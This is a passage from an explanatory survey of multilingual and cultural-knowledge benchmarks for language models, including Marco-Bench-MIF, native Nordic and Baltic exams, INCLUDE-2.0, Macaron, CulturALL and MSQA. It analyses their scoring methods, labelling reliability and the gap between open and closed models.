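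The benchmark has two scores. The prompt-level score counts a reply only if it follows every instruction in the prompt, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. A reply that has the three bullet points but lacks a required postscript scores zero at the prompt level and one out of two at the instruction level. The table gives both scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Aya 23 8B, a small open-weight model from Cohere.

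| Model and language | Prompt level, localised (%) | Prompt level, machine-translated (%) | Instruction level, localised (%) | Instruction level, machine-translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Arabic | 75.90 | 75.40 | 88.95 | 88.10 |
| Claude, Spanish | 81.85 | 81.50 | 92.20 | 87.35 |
| Claude, Malay | 78.65 | 80.90 | 86.20 | 87.85 |
| Claude, Yoruba | 55.45 | 48.35 | 69.15 | 63.25 |
| Claude, Chinese | 75.40 | 72.30 | 89.45 | 87.60 |
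| Aya, Arabic | 37.15 | 34.10 | 63.45 | 62.55 |
| Aya, Spanish | 28.95 | 31.95 | 58.40 | 42.75 |
| Aya, Malay | 25.80 | 25.00 | 39.20 | 38.20 |
| Aya, Yoruba | 10.35 | 8.95 | 21.40 | 18.40 |
| Aya, Chinese | 26.15 | 20.50 | 53.10 | 48.35 |

Localisation raised Claude's score most in Yoruba, by 7.1 points at the prompt level, and slightly lowered it in Malay. Aya gained 5.65 points in Chinese and lost 3 in Spanish. With 541 prompts, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

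Oddly, localisation apparently raised Aya's instruction-level score in Spanish by almost 16 points but lowered its prompt-level score. All 25 models in this comparison scored higher on localised Spanish at the instruction level, but most did not at the prompt level. The two Spanish versions may not have been scored in the same way, so the instruction-level figures for Spanish are weak evidence.

The abstract of *Marco-Bench-MIF* says that machine-translated data underestimates accuracy by 7–22%, and *IndicIFEval* (2026), a later test for 14 Indian languages, repeats the figure. The detailed results do not support it as a general finding. Averaged over the 25 models, localisation raised prompt-level scores by 2.5 points in Arabic, 2.4 in Yoruba and 1.6 in Chinese, and lowered them by about a point in Spanish and Malay. GPT-4o did 5.1 points worse on the localised Yoruba prompts, while the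 open-weight Llama 3.3 70B did 9.2 points better. (The discussion of Aya's Arabic results also reports a drop of 20.65 points at the instruction level, where the tables show a gain of 0.9.)

The benchmark is more informative about differences between languages. Averaged over both scores, Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.5% in English and Claude 90.3%, but in Yoruba Llama scored 37.5% and Claude 62.3%. Llama could clearly follow such instructions in English, so its low Yoruba score is more likely due to weak Yoruba. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) has since used Marco-Bench-MIF as one source for an instruction test in 50 European languages.

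Even where localisation raised a score, the comparison cannot show that cultural familiarity was the reason, because the localised prompts also had corrected translations and repaired instructions. Separating the effects would require a third version with the same corrections but the original Thanksgiving story. A high score also does not show that a model knows the culture. The program checks only whether the reply obeys the instructions, so a story that gets every detail of Diwali wrong can still pass.

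## Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian exams: when a translated test predicts local knowledge

MultiLoKo's models ranked much the same on local and translated questions, but that could be because strong models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a translated score helps to predict a model's score on a locally written test once the model's size and reading ability are known. They gave 29 open-weight models a translated MMLU and native tests in five languages, which made seven pairings. DeepL, a commercial translation service, had translated the questions that Global MMLU's annotators had labelled, except for about 50 on which the annotators disagreed too much.

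### The native tests

The two Swedish tests have little in common. Skolprov has 545 multiple-choice questions from official exams. About 62% come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 23% from a mathematics and physics test. Doctors who trained outside the EU and the European Economic Area take the physicians' exam to get a Swedish licence, according to *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026). Only 14.3% of Skolprov's questions are culturally sensitive, about half the share in Global MMLU.

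For SwedishFacts the share is 97.8%. In *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, Kunz (2025) had two student assistants write short-answer questions about guests on a popular radio programme and about Swedish sports events. One question is what brand of bike Stig Johansson rides in the Vätternrundan cycling race (Husqvarna). The facts can be obscure even in Sweden, but a quick Google search in Swedish should find each answer.

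DanishCitizenTest comes from the official tests for citizenship and permanent residence. Nielsen collected the questions from 2016 to 2023 in *danish-citizen-tests*, including whether a judge may wear religious symbols in a Danish courtroom (no). For NRK-Quiz, *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues, 2025) adapted quizzes published by Norway's public broadcaster. Thellmann and colleagues used the 3,600 questions in Bokmål, the more common of the country's two written standards. One question is what the northern expression "læsta" means, and the answer, according to *NorEval* (2025), is woollen socks.

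For *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) compiled 1,614 questions from Estonian state school exams, a set called Exam-ET here. Nearly a third of the questions test Estonian as a second language, which MMLU does not cover. The other two tests are the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE, the forerunner of INCLUDE-2.0.

### How far the rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that about 22 pairs are in opposite order on the two tests, and a tau of 0.51 means about 100 are. The last two columns below show how many of the top five and top three models on the native test also ranked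 that high on the translated one.

| Native test | Questions | Culturally sensitive (%) | Tau | Shared top five | Shared top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 14.3 | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 1,614 | 45.1 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 534 | 69.3 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 85.8 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest | 668 | 95.4 | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
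| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 224 | 16.5 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 97.8 | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

The choice of models probably explains much of why most of these values are high. The models ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, in four widely separated size groups, and in 315 of the 406 pairs the two models came from different groups. If the larger model won all 315 of those comparisons on both tests, and the order within each group were random, tau would still average 315/406, or about 0.78. Real models do not follow size this neatly, but a tau of 0.82 for the Danish test is weak evidence that translated MMLU measures knowledge of Denmark.

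*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a similar effect for ten leading models in ten languages. Accuracy on Global MMLU correlated at 0.84 with a separate score for cultural sensitivity. After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation fell to 0.23.

### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues therefore fitted two formulas to the 29 models in each pairing:

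baseline: native score = *a* + *b* × log(parameters) + *c* × reading score

extended: native score = *a* + *b* × log(parameters) + *c* × reading score + *d* × translated score

The reading score comes from Belebele, a multiple-choice test in which each question has a short passage containing the answer. It measures language proficiency and requires little outside knowledge. For each formula, a regression fits the constants to the models' scores. R² is the share of the variance in native scores that the formula accounts for. Subtracting the baseline R² from the extended one gives the share that the translated score adds, which Thellmann and colleagues call incremental validity.

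Adding a variable never lowers R², and even a useless one usually raises it slightly, so the team used an F-test to check whether the gain was larger than chance would produce. They classed a pairing as robust if it passed this test and two others. The constant *d* had to stay above zero across the middle 95% of 5,000 random resamplings of the models, and it had to remain positive and significant whichever of the 17 model families they left out. A marginal pairing passed the F-test but failed at least one of the other checks. A null pairing failed the F-test, and the middle 95% of its *d* values included zero.

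| Native test | Baseline R² | Extended R² | Added share | Added share as % of what the baseline left unexplained | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | 89 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | 69 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | 62 | robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 53 | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | 32 | marginal |
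| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | 18 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | 5 | null |

The added share of explained variance can mislead on its own because it doesn't account for how much variance the baseline left unexplained. The added share is larger for SwedishFacts than for the Estonian school exams, but the baseline left 65% of the variance unexplained for SwedishFacts, and the translated score explained very little of that. For the Estonian exams, the baseline left less than 5% unexplained, and the translated score accounted for about half of it.

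Among models of equal size and reading ability, each additional point on translated MMLU was associated with about 1.06 more points on Skolprov, 0.31 on DanishCitizenTest and 0.14 on SwedishFacts. The DanishCitizenTest result was significant (*p* = 0.027), but not when the team removed the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. The SwedishFacts result was not significant with any set of models (*p* = 0.242 with all 29).

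Skolprov gives the strongest result but is the least informative about local knowledge, because most of the exam is medicine, mathematics and physics, which MMLU also covers. On Skolprov's 78 culturally sensitive questions alone, the added share was 0.060. NRK-Quiz provides better evidence, because the sensitive part of translated MMLU added 0.044 on its 3,088 sensitive questions, a clearly significant gain, although MMLU has almost nothing about Norway. Perhaps models that learned more about America from their training text also tended to learn more about Norway.

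Models' scores on the Danish test can be predicted well, even though the test is classed as marginal. Model size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variance, so the translated score had little to add. According to Studieskolen's *Indfødsretsprøven*, 35 of the 45 questions in the current citizenship test are based on official study material. Facts from such material are likely to appear in many documents, so larger models may have picked up more of them.

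Model size predicted scores much less well on SwedishFacts. In Kunz's own tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 25.0% in Swedish. EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, scored 23.1%, as did a version of Llama 3 8B with continued pretraining on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. A model a third of the size can apparently score almost as well if it was trained on enough Swedish text, and neither its parameter count nor a translated American exam would show that.

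A translated MMLU also usually provided information that the English one did not. When Thellmann and colleagues included each model's English score in the baseline, the translated score still improved the prediction significantly in six of the seven pairings. SwedishFacts was again the exception.

### The conflict with Global MMLU

Global MMLU concluded that culturally sensitive questions change model rankings. Thellmann and colleagues used the same labels and found that models ranked almost the same on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions, with a rank correlation (tau) between 0.91 and 0.94 in all five languages and in English.

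The two results are closer than they sound, because Global MMLU's own figures also imply that the rankings are mostly the same. Singh and colleagues reported average moves of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones, which add up to 11. The number of swapped pairs can't exceed the number of places moved, so on average the rankings on the two parts differ on at most 11 of the 91 pairs that 14 models form. This gives an average tau of at least 0.76.

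Neither study tested what explains the rest, but the choice of models is a likely reason. Global MMLU's smallest models had 7 billion parameters, while Thellmann and colleagues included seven models with 1.7 billion or fewer, which would probably rank near the bottom on any set of questions. Thellmann and colleagues also compared equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions, which removes one source of uneven noise. The languages may matter too, since Global MMLU's average includes Chinese and Hindi, which Singh and colleagues single out as especially sensitive to cultural content. Both studies cover English, Swedish and Lithuanian, so a simple check would be to run the same models on both sets of translations in those languages.

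### How reliable the labels are

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the native questions as culturally sensitive or agnostic. To check these labels, Thellmann and colleagues had three professional native speakers independently label each of 500 native questions, 100 per language. GPT-5.2 matched the majority label on 90.6% of them. It matched the existing human labels on only 73.3% of 217 questions from Global MMLU Lite, where always choosing the more common label would have scored 51%. It missed 38% of the culturally sensitive questions in that set. Questions written for Americans often don't name the country, and the only clue may be a dollar sign or a distance in miles.

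On the native questions, GPT-5.2 more often made the opposite error. It labelled 35 agnostic questions as sensitive and 12 sensitive ones as agnostic, so the shares in the first table may be slightly too high.

The human annotators also disagreed with one another. All three chose the same label for 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. They found it even harder to say what kind of knowledge a question required. On 23 of the 500 questions, 13 of them Lithuanian, each annotator gave a different answer. Cultural and regional knowledge were especially hard to tell apart. Of the 114 questions that most annotators had called cultural, GPT-5.2 classed 44 as regional. These disagreements don't affect the robust, marginal and null classes, because the regressions behind those classes used total scores.

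### When a translated test is enough

SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven native tests without answer options, so its null result could be due to the format instead of the Swedish content. The scoring may also contribute. Kunz checked whether the expected words appeared in the reply, so Llama 3 8B got credit for calling Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach even though it then listed teams he had never managed. This method favours models that write long answers. Thellmann and colleagues point out that the translated score also added little on the multiple-choice Danish test, but the high baseline could explain that. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help settle whether the format caused the null result.

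With only 29 models, the size of the effects is uncertain. The 95% range for Skolprov's added share runs from 0.038 to 0.253. The study included no closed models, and every translation came from DeepL. Four of the five translated sets belong to the EU20 collection. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) audited EU20 with automatic tools and found that translation quality varied considerably between its tests. Translations into smaller languages can be worse. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a machine-translated Icelandic science question containing "tvíflagella", a word that does not exist in Icelandic.

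Native tests may also better reflect what users want. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite a Korean study in which model rankings on a native exam correlated at 0.94 with people's rankings, compared with 0.86 for translated MMLU.

A developer can reasonably use a translated test to draw up a shortlist for subjects that many countries teach in similar ways, such as medicine or physics, if a native speaker has checked a sample of the translations. The final choice should be based on native questions, because even on the three tests where the top five models matched, the top three did not. For knowledge of local people, events and institutions, a developer should use native questions from the start, preferably more than the 224 in the Estonian part of INCLUDE, whose results changed when the team left out the Qwen models. Native questions are also the only way to measure how much a model knows, since a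 model can rank first and still get three out of four questions about Sweden wrong.

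## INCLUDE-2.0: open and closed models compared in 91 languages

Exams are a good source of native questions because almost every country writes its own. In *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from exams in 52 countries, including university entrance papers, medical licensing tests and driving tests. They used only an exam's subject to judge how much local knowledge its questions required, so a low score on a country's law exams could mean that a model lacked local facts or was bad at law in general.

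*INCLUDE-2.0*, from the same research group at the Swiss university EPFL, labels each question separately. It has more than 220,000 four-option exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. About 78% of the questions are previously unpublished, which makes it less likely that models saw them with their answers in training. Native speakers checked the text against the original exams and removed questions that depended on pictures. Contributors of new material could choose co-authorship or a payment starting at 50 to 70 cents per question.

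The number of questions ranges from 130 in Slovak to 24,102 in Persian, but each language counts equally in the averages, so one Slovak question counts about 185 times as much as a Persian one. The 32 African languages make up more than a third of every overall score.

### Four types of question

| Type | What determines the answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local; the answer is the same everywhere | a law of physics, how a drug acts on the body |
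| Region-conditional | The rules or conventions of a particular country | a speed limit, the voting age |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place that is easy to find, including in English | a capital city, a major war |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place that appears mainly in local-language or specialised sources | a traditional instrument, a regional cooking technique |

The region-conditional type also covers disputed matters, such as how to interpret a historical event. For these, the correct answer is the one the country's examiners accept.

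GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's closed models, assigned the labels. Its instructions were to check first whether the answer depended on local rules, next whether it was the same everywhere, and then whether it was a widely documented fact about a place. It labeled the remaining questions region-embedded.

Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 questions, 25 of each type, without seeing GPT-5.5's choices. They agreed with each other on 76%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.676. GPT-5.5 matched their labels 79.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.727. (The main text of *INCLUDE-2.0* gives the 76% as agreement between people and GPT-5.5, but the detailed account in its appendix attributes it to the two people.)

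GPT-5.5 therefore agreed with the annotators about as much as they agreed with each other. The labels could still be wrong, especially at the boundary between anchored and embedded facts, because the team had no independent measure of how well English sources cover each fact. Counting documents, as Liu and colleagues did with OLMo's training text, would give the labels a firmer basis.

### The gap by type

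INCLUDE-2.0 tested four closed models and 19 open-weight ones. The table gives in-language accuracy for two of the closed models and three of the open ones. In-language accuracy is the share of questions a model answered correctly in their original language.

| Model | Agnostic (%) | Conditional (%) | Anchored (%) | Embedded (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | | | | |
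| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7 | 55.1 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 41.4 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 |

Gemma 4-31B, the best open model, scored 12.4 points below Gemini overall. The gap was 10.2 points on region-agnostic questions, 11.2 on region-conditional, 6.4 on region-anchored and 18.2 on region-embedded.

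Missing local facts cannot explain the 10.2-point gap on the agnostic questions, which require none. Weaker command of the languages, weaker reasoning or both must be responsible. If the same weakness lowered Gemma's scores by about 10 points on every type of question, it did better than expected on widely documented facts and about 8 points worse than expected on facts from local sources. This estimate is rough because the types cover different subjects, and the agnostic questions include much of the mathematics and science. In the first INCLUDE paper, Romanou and colleagues compared results within a single subject, history, but only for GPT-4o. It did better on general history than on national history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

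Gemma's deficit against each of the other three closed models was also largest on embedded questions. The smallest of these deficits was 5.5 points, against GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that scored 70.1% overall. Gemma slightly outscored that model on conditional and anchored questions.

The conditional scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because each prompt named the country the question came from. EPFL's *Beyond translation* gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that answers a question about local traffic rules in fluent Greek but bases its answer on UK law. Naming Greece in the prompt removes most of the reason for that mistake. The scores therefore measure whether a model can apply a country's rules when the prompt names the country, but not which country's rules it would apply otherwise.

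### Why the average drop looks the same

The group averages seem to contradict Gemma's results. Accuracy was lower on embedded questions than on anchored ones by an average of 14.5 points for the closed models and 14.4 for the open ones, as if facts from local sources were equally hard for both.

The average drops for open and closed models probably match because many open models were already close to guessing. A model that gets 36% of anchored questions right can lose only about 11 points before it reaches the 25% chance level. Nine of the 19 open models scored below 46% on anchored questions, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average. Eight scored above 60%, and their accuracy fell by 21.6 points on average. Each of those eight lost more than any closed model did. This explanation is inferred from the published scores, and the team did not test it.

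The chance correction introduced earlier, (accuracy − 25)/75, makes the difference easier to see. The last column below divides each model's corrected score on embedded questions by its corrected score on anchored ones.

| Model | Fall in raw accuracy (points) | Corrected score, anchored (%) | Corrected score, embedded (%) | Embedded as % of anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.2 | 82 | 67 | 82 |
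| GPT-5.5 | 13.6 | 81 | 63 | 78 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 23.0 | 73 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20.1 | 54 | 27 | 50 |
| Apertus-70B | 12.9 | 27 | 10 | 36 |

Apertus and GPT-5.5 lost a similar number of raw points. After the correction, Apertus's score fell by almost two-thirds and GPT-5.5's by less than a quarter.

Some drop on embedded questions follows from the definition, because GPT-5.5 selected them for being hard to find in English. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, which could distort the results. If it tends to label a fact as obscure when it cannot answer the question, more of its errors would fall in the embedded type and its drop would look too large. But it dropped 13.6 points, less than Claude Opus 4.7 (16.3) and GPT-5.4-mini (16.9), so any such bias is probably modest.

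### Answer format and model size

The models could reason before answering, but had to put their answer's letter inside a tag. If the tag was missing, the scoring program searched for the letter in other common forms, and it gave zero to replies it still could not parse. A model can therefore score low because it did not follow the answer format. This may partly explain why Apertus-70B, which was trained on many languages from the start, scored 6.6 points below Gemma 3-4B, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters.

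Tests on the first INCLUDE show how much such choices can matter. Llama 3.1-70B scored 70.6% when Romanou and colleagues gave it five sample questions with answers, but 60.6% when they gave it none and told it to think step by step. GPT-4o gained 3.1 points on average when they raised the limit on its replies from 50 to 512 tokens. It gained 17.2 points in Uzbek, because under the shorter limit it often explained the context first and ran out of room before answering.

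INCLUDE-2.0 ran the GPT models with low reasoning effort but turned on reasoning mode for the open models that had one, including Gemma 4. This could have made the gap between closed and open models look smaller than it is.

Model size could have the opposite effect, since no open model in the study had more than about 70 billion parameters and the closed models' sizes are unknown. Within the Gemma 3 family, accuracy on embedded questions rose from 36.1% with 4 billion parameters to 46.9% with 27 billion. But size is only part of the explanation. Gemma 4-31B, slightly larger than the biggest Gemma 3, scored another 10 points higher, and Llama 3.1-70B scored lower than both.

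Much larger open models have done better on the original INCLUDE benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 85.6% for its Qwen3.5-397B and 83.3% for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Among the closed models in the same comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.5%, GPT-5.2 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 86.2%. The best open model was 4.9 points behind the best closed one and 0.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

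That suggests the 12.4-point gap on INCLUDE-2.0 overstates how far the largest open models trail closed ones. The evidence is inconclusive because the first INCLUDE covers fewer than half as many languages and has been public for longer, so more of its questions may have entered training text. Running Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 on INCLUDE-2.0's embedded questions would show whether they also trail closed models most on those questions.

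### The same questions in English

GPT-5.5 also translated every question into English. On the three types that need regional knowledge, all four closed models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of 20 open models did better in English, by up to 11 points. (This analysis counts a second version of Apertus-70B as a separate model, and others in *INCLUDE-2.0* refer to 22 or 23 models in total, so their averages are not all strictly comparable.)

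Over all questions, Gemma 4-31B scored 64.7% in English, and the best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 71.3%. This 6.6-point gap was about half the gap in the original languages. A Yoruba speaker who uses an open model may therefore be at a larger disadvantage than a test in English would suggest.

Part of that difference may come from the translations, which people did not fully check. A local term can lose the detail that identifies it when GPT-5.5 translates it into English. This would lower strong models' scores the most, because they had more correct answers to begin with. On embedded questions, Gemini fell from 75.2% in the original languages to 63.3% in English, while Apertus-70B rose from 32.2% to 32.8%.

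The team then tested whether larger open models have a smaller English advantage. They used only region-agnostic questions, so that missing local facts would not affect the result, and fitted this formula:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × log(parameters) + *c* × *L* + *d* × *L* × log(parameters)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one. *L* is 1 if the question is in its original language and 0 if it is in English. The team also allowed for differences between model families, languages and individual questions, and subtracted the average across the models from log(parameters). The estimate for *b* was 0.430, so larger models did better. The estimate for *c* was −0.371, so a model of average size did worse in the original language than in English.

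The constant *d* measures how that disadvantage changes as models grow. Its estimate was 0.079, which would mean a slight narrowing, but the range of plausible values ran from −0.214 to 0.447. An increase of one unit in log(parameters) would more than cancel the average disadvantage at the upper end of that range, but increase it by more than half at the lower end. The result is inconclusive, so a developer cannot assume that a larger open model will narrow the gap between English and Hausa or Nepali.

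### Differences between countries and languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* calls a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group did no better than guessing in both the original language and English. This was true of 13.6% of the anchored and embedded questions. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each with more than 5,000 questions of these types. Qatar and Israel had even higher shares, but with fewer than 260 questions each. Including Israel's region-conditional questions lowered its share from 36.8% to 10.3%.

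The team considers missing knowledge the most plausible explanation. But on about half of the knowledge-dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than guessing, which missing knowledge alone would not produce. They may have learned the same false information, which leads them to choose the same wrong option. An error in the answer key, a misleading translation or unreadable replies would also push their scores below chance. Many of these questions are in languages with little text online, such as Ga and Tyap, where GPT-5.5's translations are probably less reliable. Native speakers could settle this by checking a sample of the questions on which the models did worst.

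The Galician scores raise a similar doubt. No model scored above 31.7%, although Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, which models generally handle well. A fault in the 350 Galician questions or their answer key seems more likely than near-total ignorance in every model.

Unlike MultiLoKo, INCLUDE-2.0 separates countries that share a language. For 16 Spanish-speaking countries, it compares accuracy on questions in Spanish with accuracy on their English translations, averaged over 22 models. Accuracy was higher in Spanish by 2.3 points for questions from Costa Rica and 1.4 for Cuba, almost the same in both languages for Spain, and lower in Spanish by 1.6 points for Uruguay and 4.4 for Panama. The Panama figure is based on only 40 questions.

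*INCLUDE-2.0* warns against using these differences to judge which country the models know best, because each country's exams have their own subjects and difficulty. Of the 14,672 Spanish questions, 4,327 come from Spain and only 20 from Nicaragua, so an average for Spanish also hides how little evidence there is for some countries.

The overall ranking matched the ranking within most languages fairly well, but it was less reliable for choosing the best model in a given language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall and in 55 of the 91 languages. Other models beat it in the remaining 36, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. In Azerbaijani, for example, GPT-5.5 led by 83.9% to 83.0%, a difference few users would notice.

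Small open models beat Gemini in a few languages, mostly where every model did badly. Gemma 3-4B came first in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, with 27.0%, barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B led in the Nigerian language Tangale with 34.1%, against Gemini's 25.3%. These results are a poor reason to choose a small model, since it would still get most questions wrong. Maithili, an Indian language, is a more interesting exception. Gemma 3-12B scored 47.1% and Gemini 37.1%, though on only 245 questions.

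### Macaron: everyday culture in 20 countries

Exams favour what schools and licensing bodies consider important. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday culture instead, using 100 question templates. One template is about how many of four listed gifts would be suitable for a friend's wedding. Native speakers from 20 countries filled in the blanks with local content, first in English and then in their own language. Each of the resulting 1,977 scenarios also became true-or-false statements, bringing the total to 11,862 questions.

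Closed models that reasoned before answering scored 80.8% on average, other closed models 74.8% and open models 58.0%. The open average is a poor guide to the strongest open models, because seven of the 12 had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Those seven averaged about 50%, and the other five about 69%. Without the small models, the open group trails the closed models without reasoning by about 6 points instead of 16.8. The best open model, DeepSeek v3.1 with reasoning, scored 75.1%, about the same as the average for closed models without reasoning but 11.4 points below the best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning.

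The group averages also do not measure the benefit of reasoning, because the groups contain different models. With reasoning, DeepSeek v3.1 gained 6.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4.5.

Many open models did little better than chance on the true-or-false statements, so Elsetohy and colleagues counted how often a model judged both the true and the false version of a scenario correctly. The closed reasoning models did so for 62.1% of pairs and the open models for 18.2%. Guessing at random on each statement would get 25% of pairs right. The open models probably scored below that because they tended to give the same answer to both statements, which guarantees one error.

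A low score on Macaron does not always mean that a model lacks cultural knowledge. The hardest templates all asked "how many", and models averaged 37.5% on the one about wedding gifts. A model that is right about three gifts and wrong about the fourth gives the wrong total and gets no credit. By contrast, models averaged 92.5% when asked which country a person with a given surname most likely came from.

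On Macaron's multiple-choice questions, the closed models did slightly better in English than in the local languages, but on INCLUDE-2.0 they did better in the local languages. This may be because Macaron's annotators wrote in English first, while INCLUDE-2.0's questions were first written in the local language, and translation in either direction can lose useful detail. Open models had more trouble with local languages on both tests, and on Macaron they scored 6.8 points lower in local languages than in English.

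### CulturALL: practical tasks

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 practical tasks in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. One task, in Chinese, requires a model to work out which festival falls in late August and which flowers would suit it. GPT-4o graded the models' short answers. Without web search, the best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 37.9%, and the best open model, Qwen3-235B, scored 23.7%.

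This is weak evidence about open models in general, since Lin and colleagues tested only two, both from the Qwen3 family. Alibaba's closed model, Qwen-Max, scored 19.0%, lower than the company's open model, so how a developer trains a model evidently matters more than whether it publishes the weights.

The scores are low partly by design. Annotators tried to make a draft question harder if at least two of three older models could answer it, and the final set excludes any question that every tested configuration got right. On the hardest questions, Gemini scored 10.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 4.7%, a gap of 5.4 points, compared with 23.6 points on the easiest. The smaller gap on the hardest questions may be another floor effect.

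Some of the material is also less local than it looks. Chinese annotators who had studied the languages handled the English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish parts. Other questions began as posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. GPT-4o translated these posts into the language of the country they described. A question about Spain may therefore test what Chinese visitors write about the country, which may differ from what people living there would ask.

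## MSQA: short answers from local sources, and whether web search helps

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for short answers, whereas INCLUDE-2.0 used multiple-choice questions. Native speakers wrote the MSQA questions from local sources. The team comes from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot), Nanjing University and two other groups.

MSQA has 1,064 questions in 11 languages. English and Chinese have about 150 each, and French, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai have between 80 and 95 each. Some questions are very obscure. One in Malay asks how many times a particular gong sounds at the end of a Murut Kolor burial for a man and how many for a woman. One in Russian asks where and when the first congress of council-employed doctors in Tver province opened (Tver, 7 June 1871).

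### How the team wrote and checked the questions

Building MSQA took five stages. The team first collected local-language material, including encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries, forums and folklore websites. Native speakers then used this material to write questions, each with a source and a single short answer that would not change over time.

In the third stage, software searched for evidence and checked that each answer was unique. Three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, also tried every question in five separate runs. If they answered a question correctly in more than three runs, a person reviewed it and could revise it, replace it or change its difficulty level. Inspectors then checked the wording and sources, and native speakers did a final check.

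The dataset probably still contains some errors. *MSQA* gives 1916 as the reference answer to a sample question about when Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal. The correct year is 1815. This may be a misprint in the article, but if the dataset has the same date, a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

Annotators and inspectors assigned the final difficulty levels. Easy questions cover what most people in a culture know, medium ones cover regional or community customs, and hard ones cover obscure institutions, history, language or folklore. Eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. Questions tend to be harder in Japanese and easier in Thai and Portuguese, so a model's Japanese and Thai scores don't show which country it knows better.

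The test is mainly about culture and history. Of the models' wrong answers, 47.3% confused one custom, belief or symbol with another, and only 2.6% concerned laws or official institutions. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can help someone file taxes. Like MultiLoKo, it also combines countries that share a language, so the Portuguese questions cover both Brazil and Portugal.

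### How the F score treats non-answers

Chen and colleagues asked each of 21 models every question five times, in the question's original language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each reply with the reference answer and marked it as correct, wrong or a non-answer, meaning a refusal or a statement of uncertainty.

Let *C* be the share of all questions that a model answered correctly and *N* the share it did not answer. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted is then *A* = *C*/(1 − *N*). The main score, F, is the harmonic mean of *C* and *A*, an average that is pulled towards the lower of the two:

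F = 2 × *C* × *A* / (*C* + *A*) = *C* / (1 − *N*/2)

Neither a wrong answer nor a non-answer adds to *C*, but a non-answer reduces the denominator, so it lowers F less than a wrong answer does. If one model answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, its F is 50. If another attempts only 60 and gets 40 right, its F is 0.40/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50, or 50 as a percentage. The two models have the same F, but the first gave 50 wrong answers and the second gave 20.

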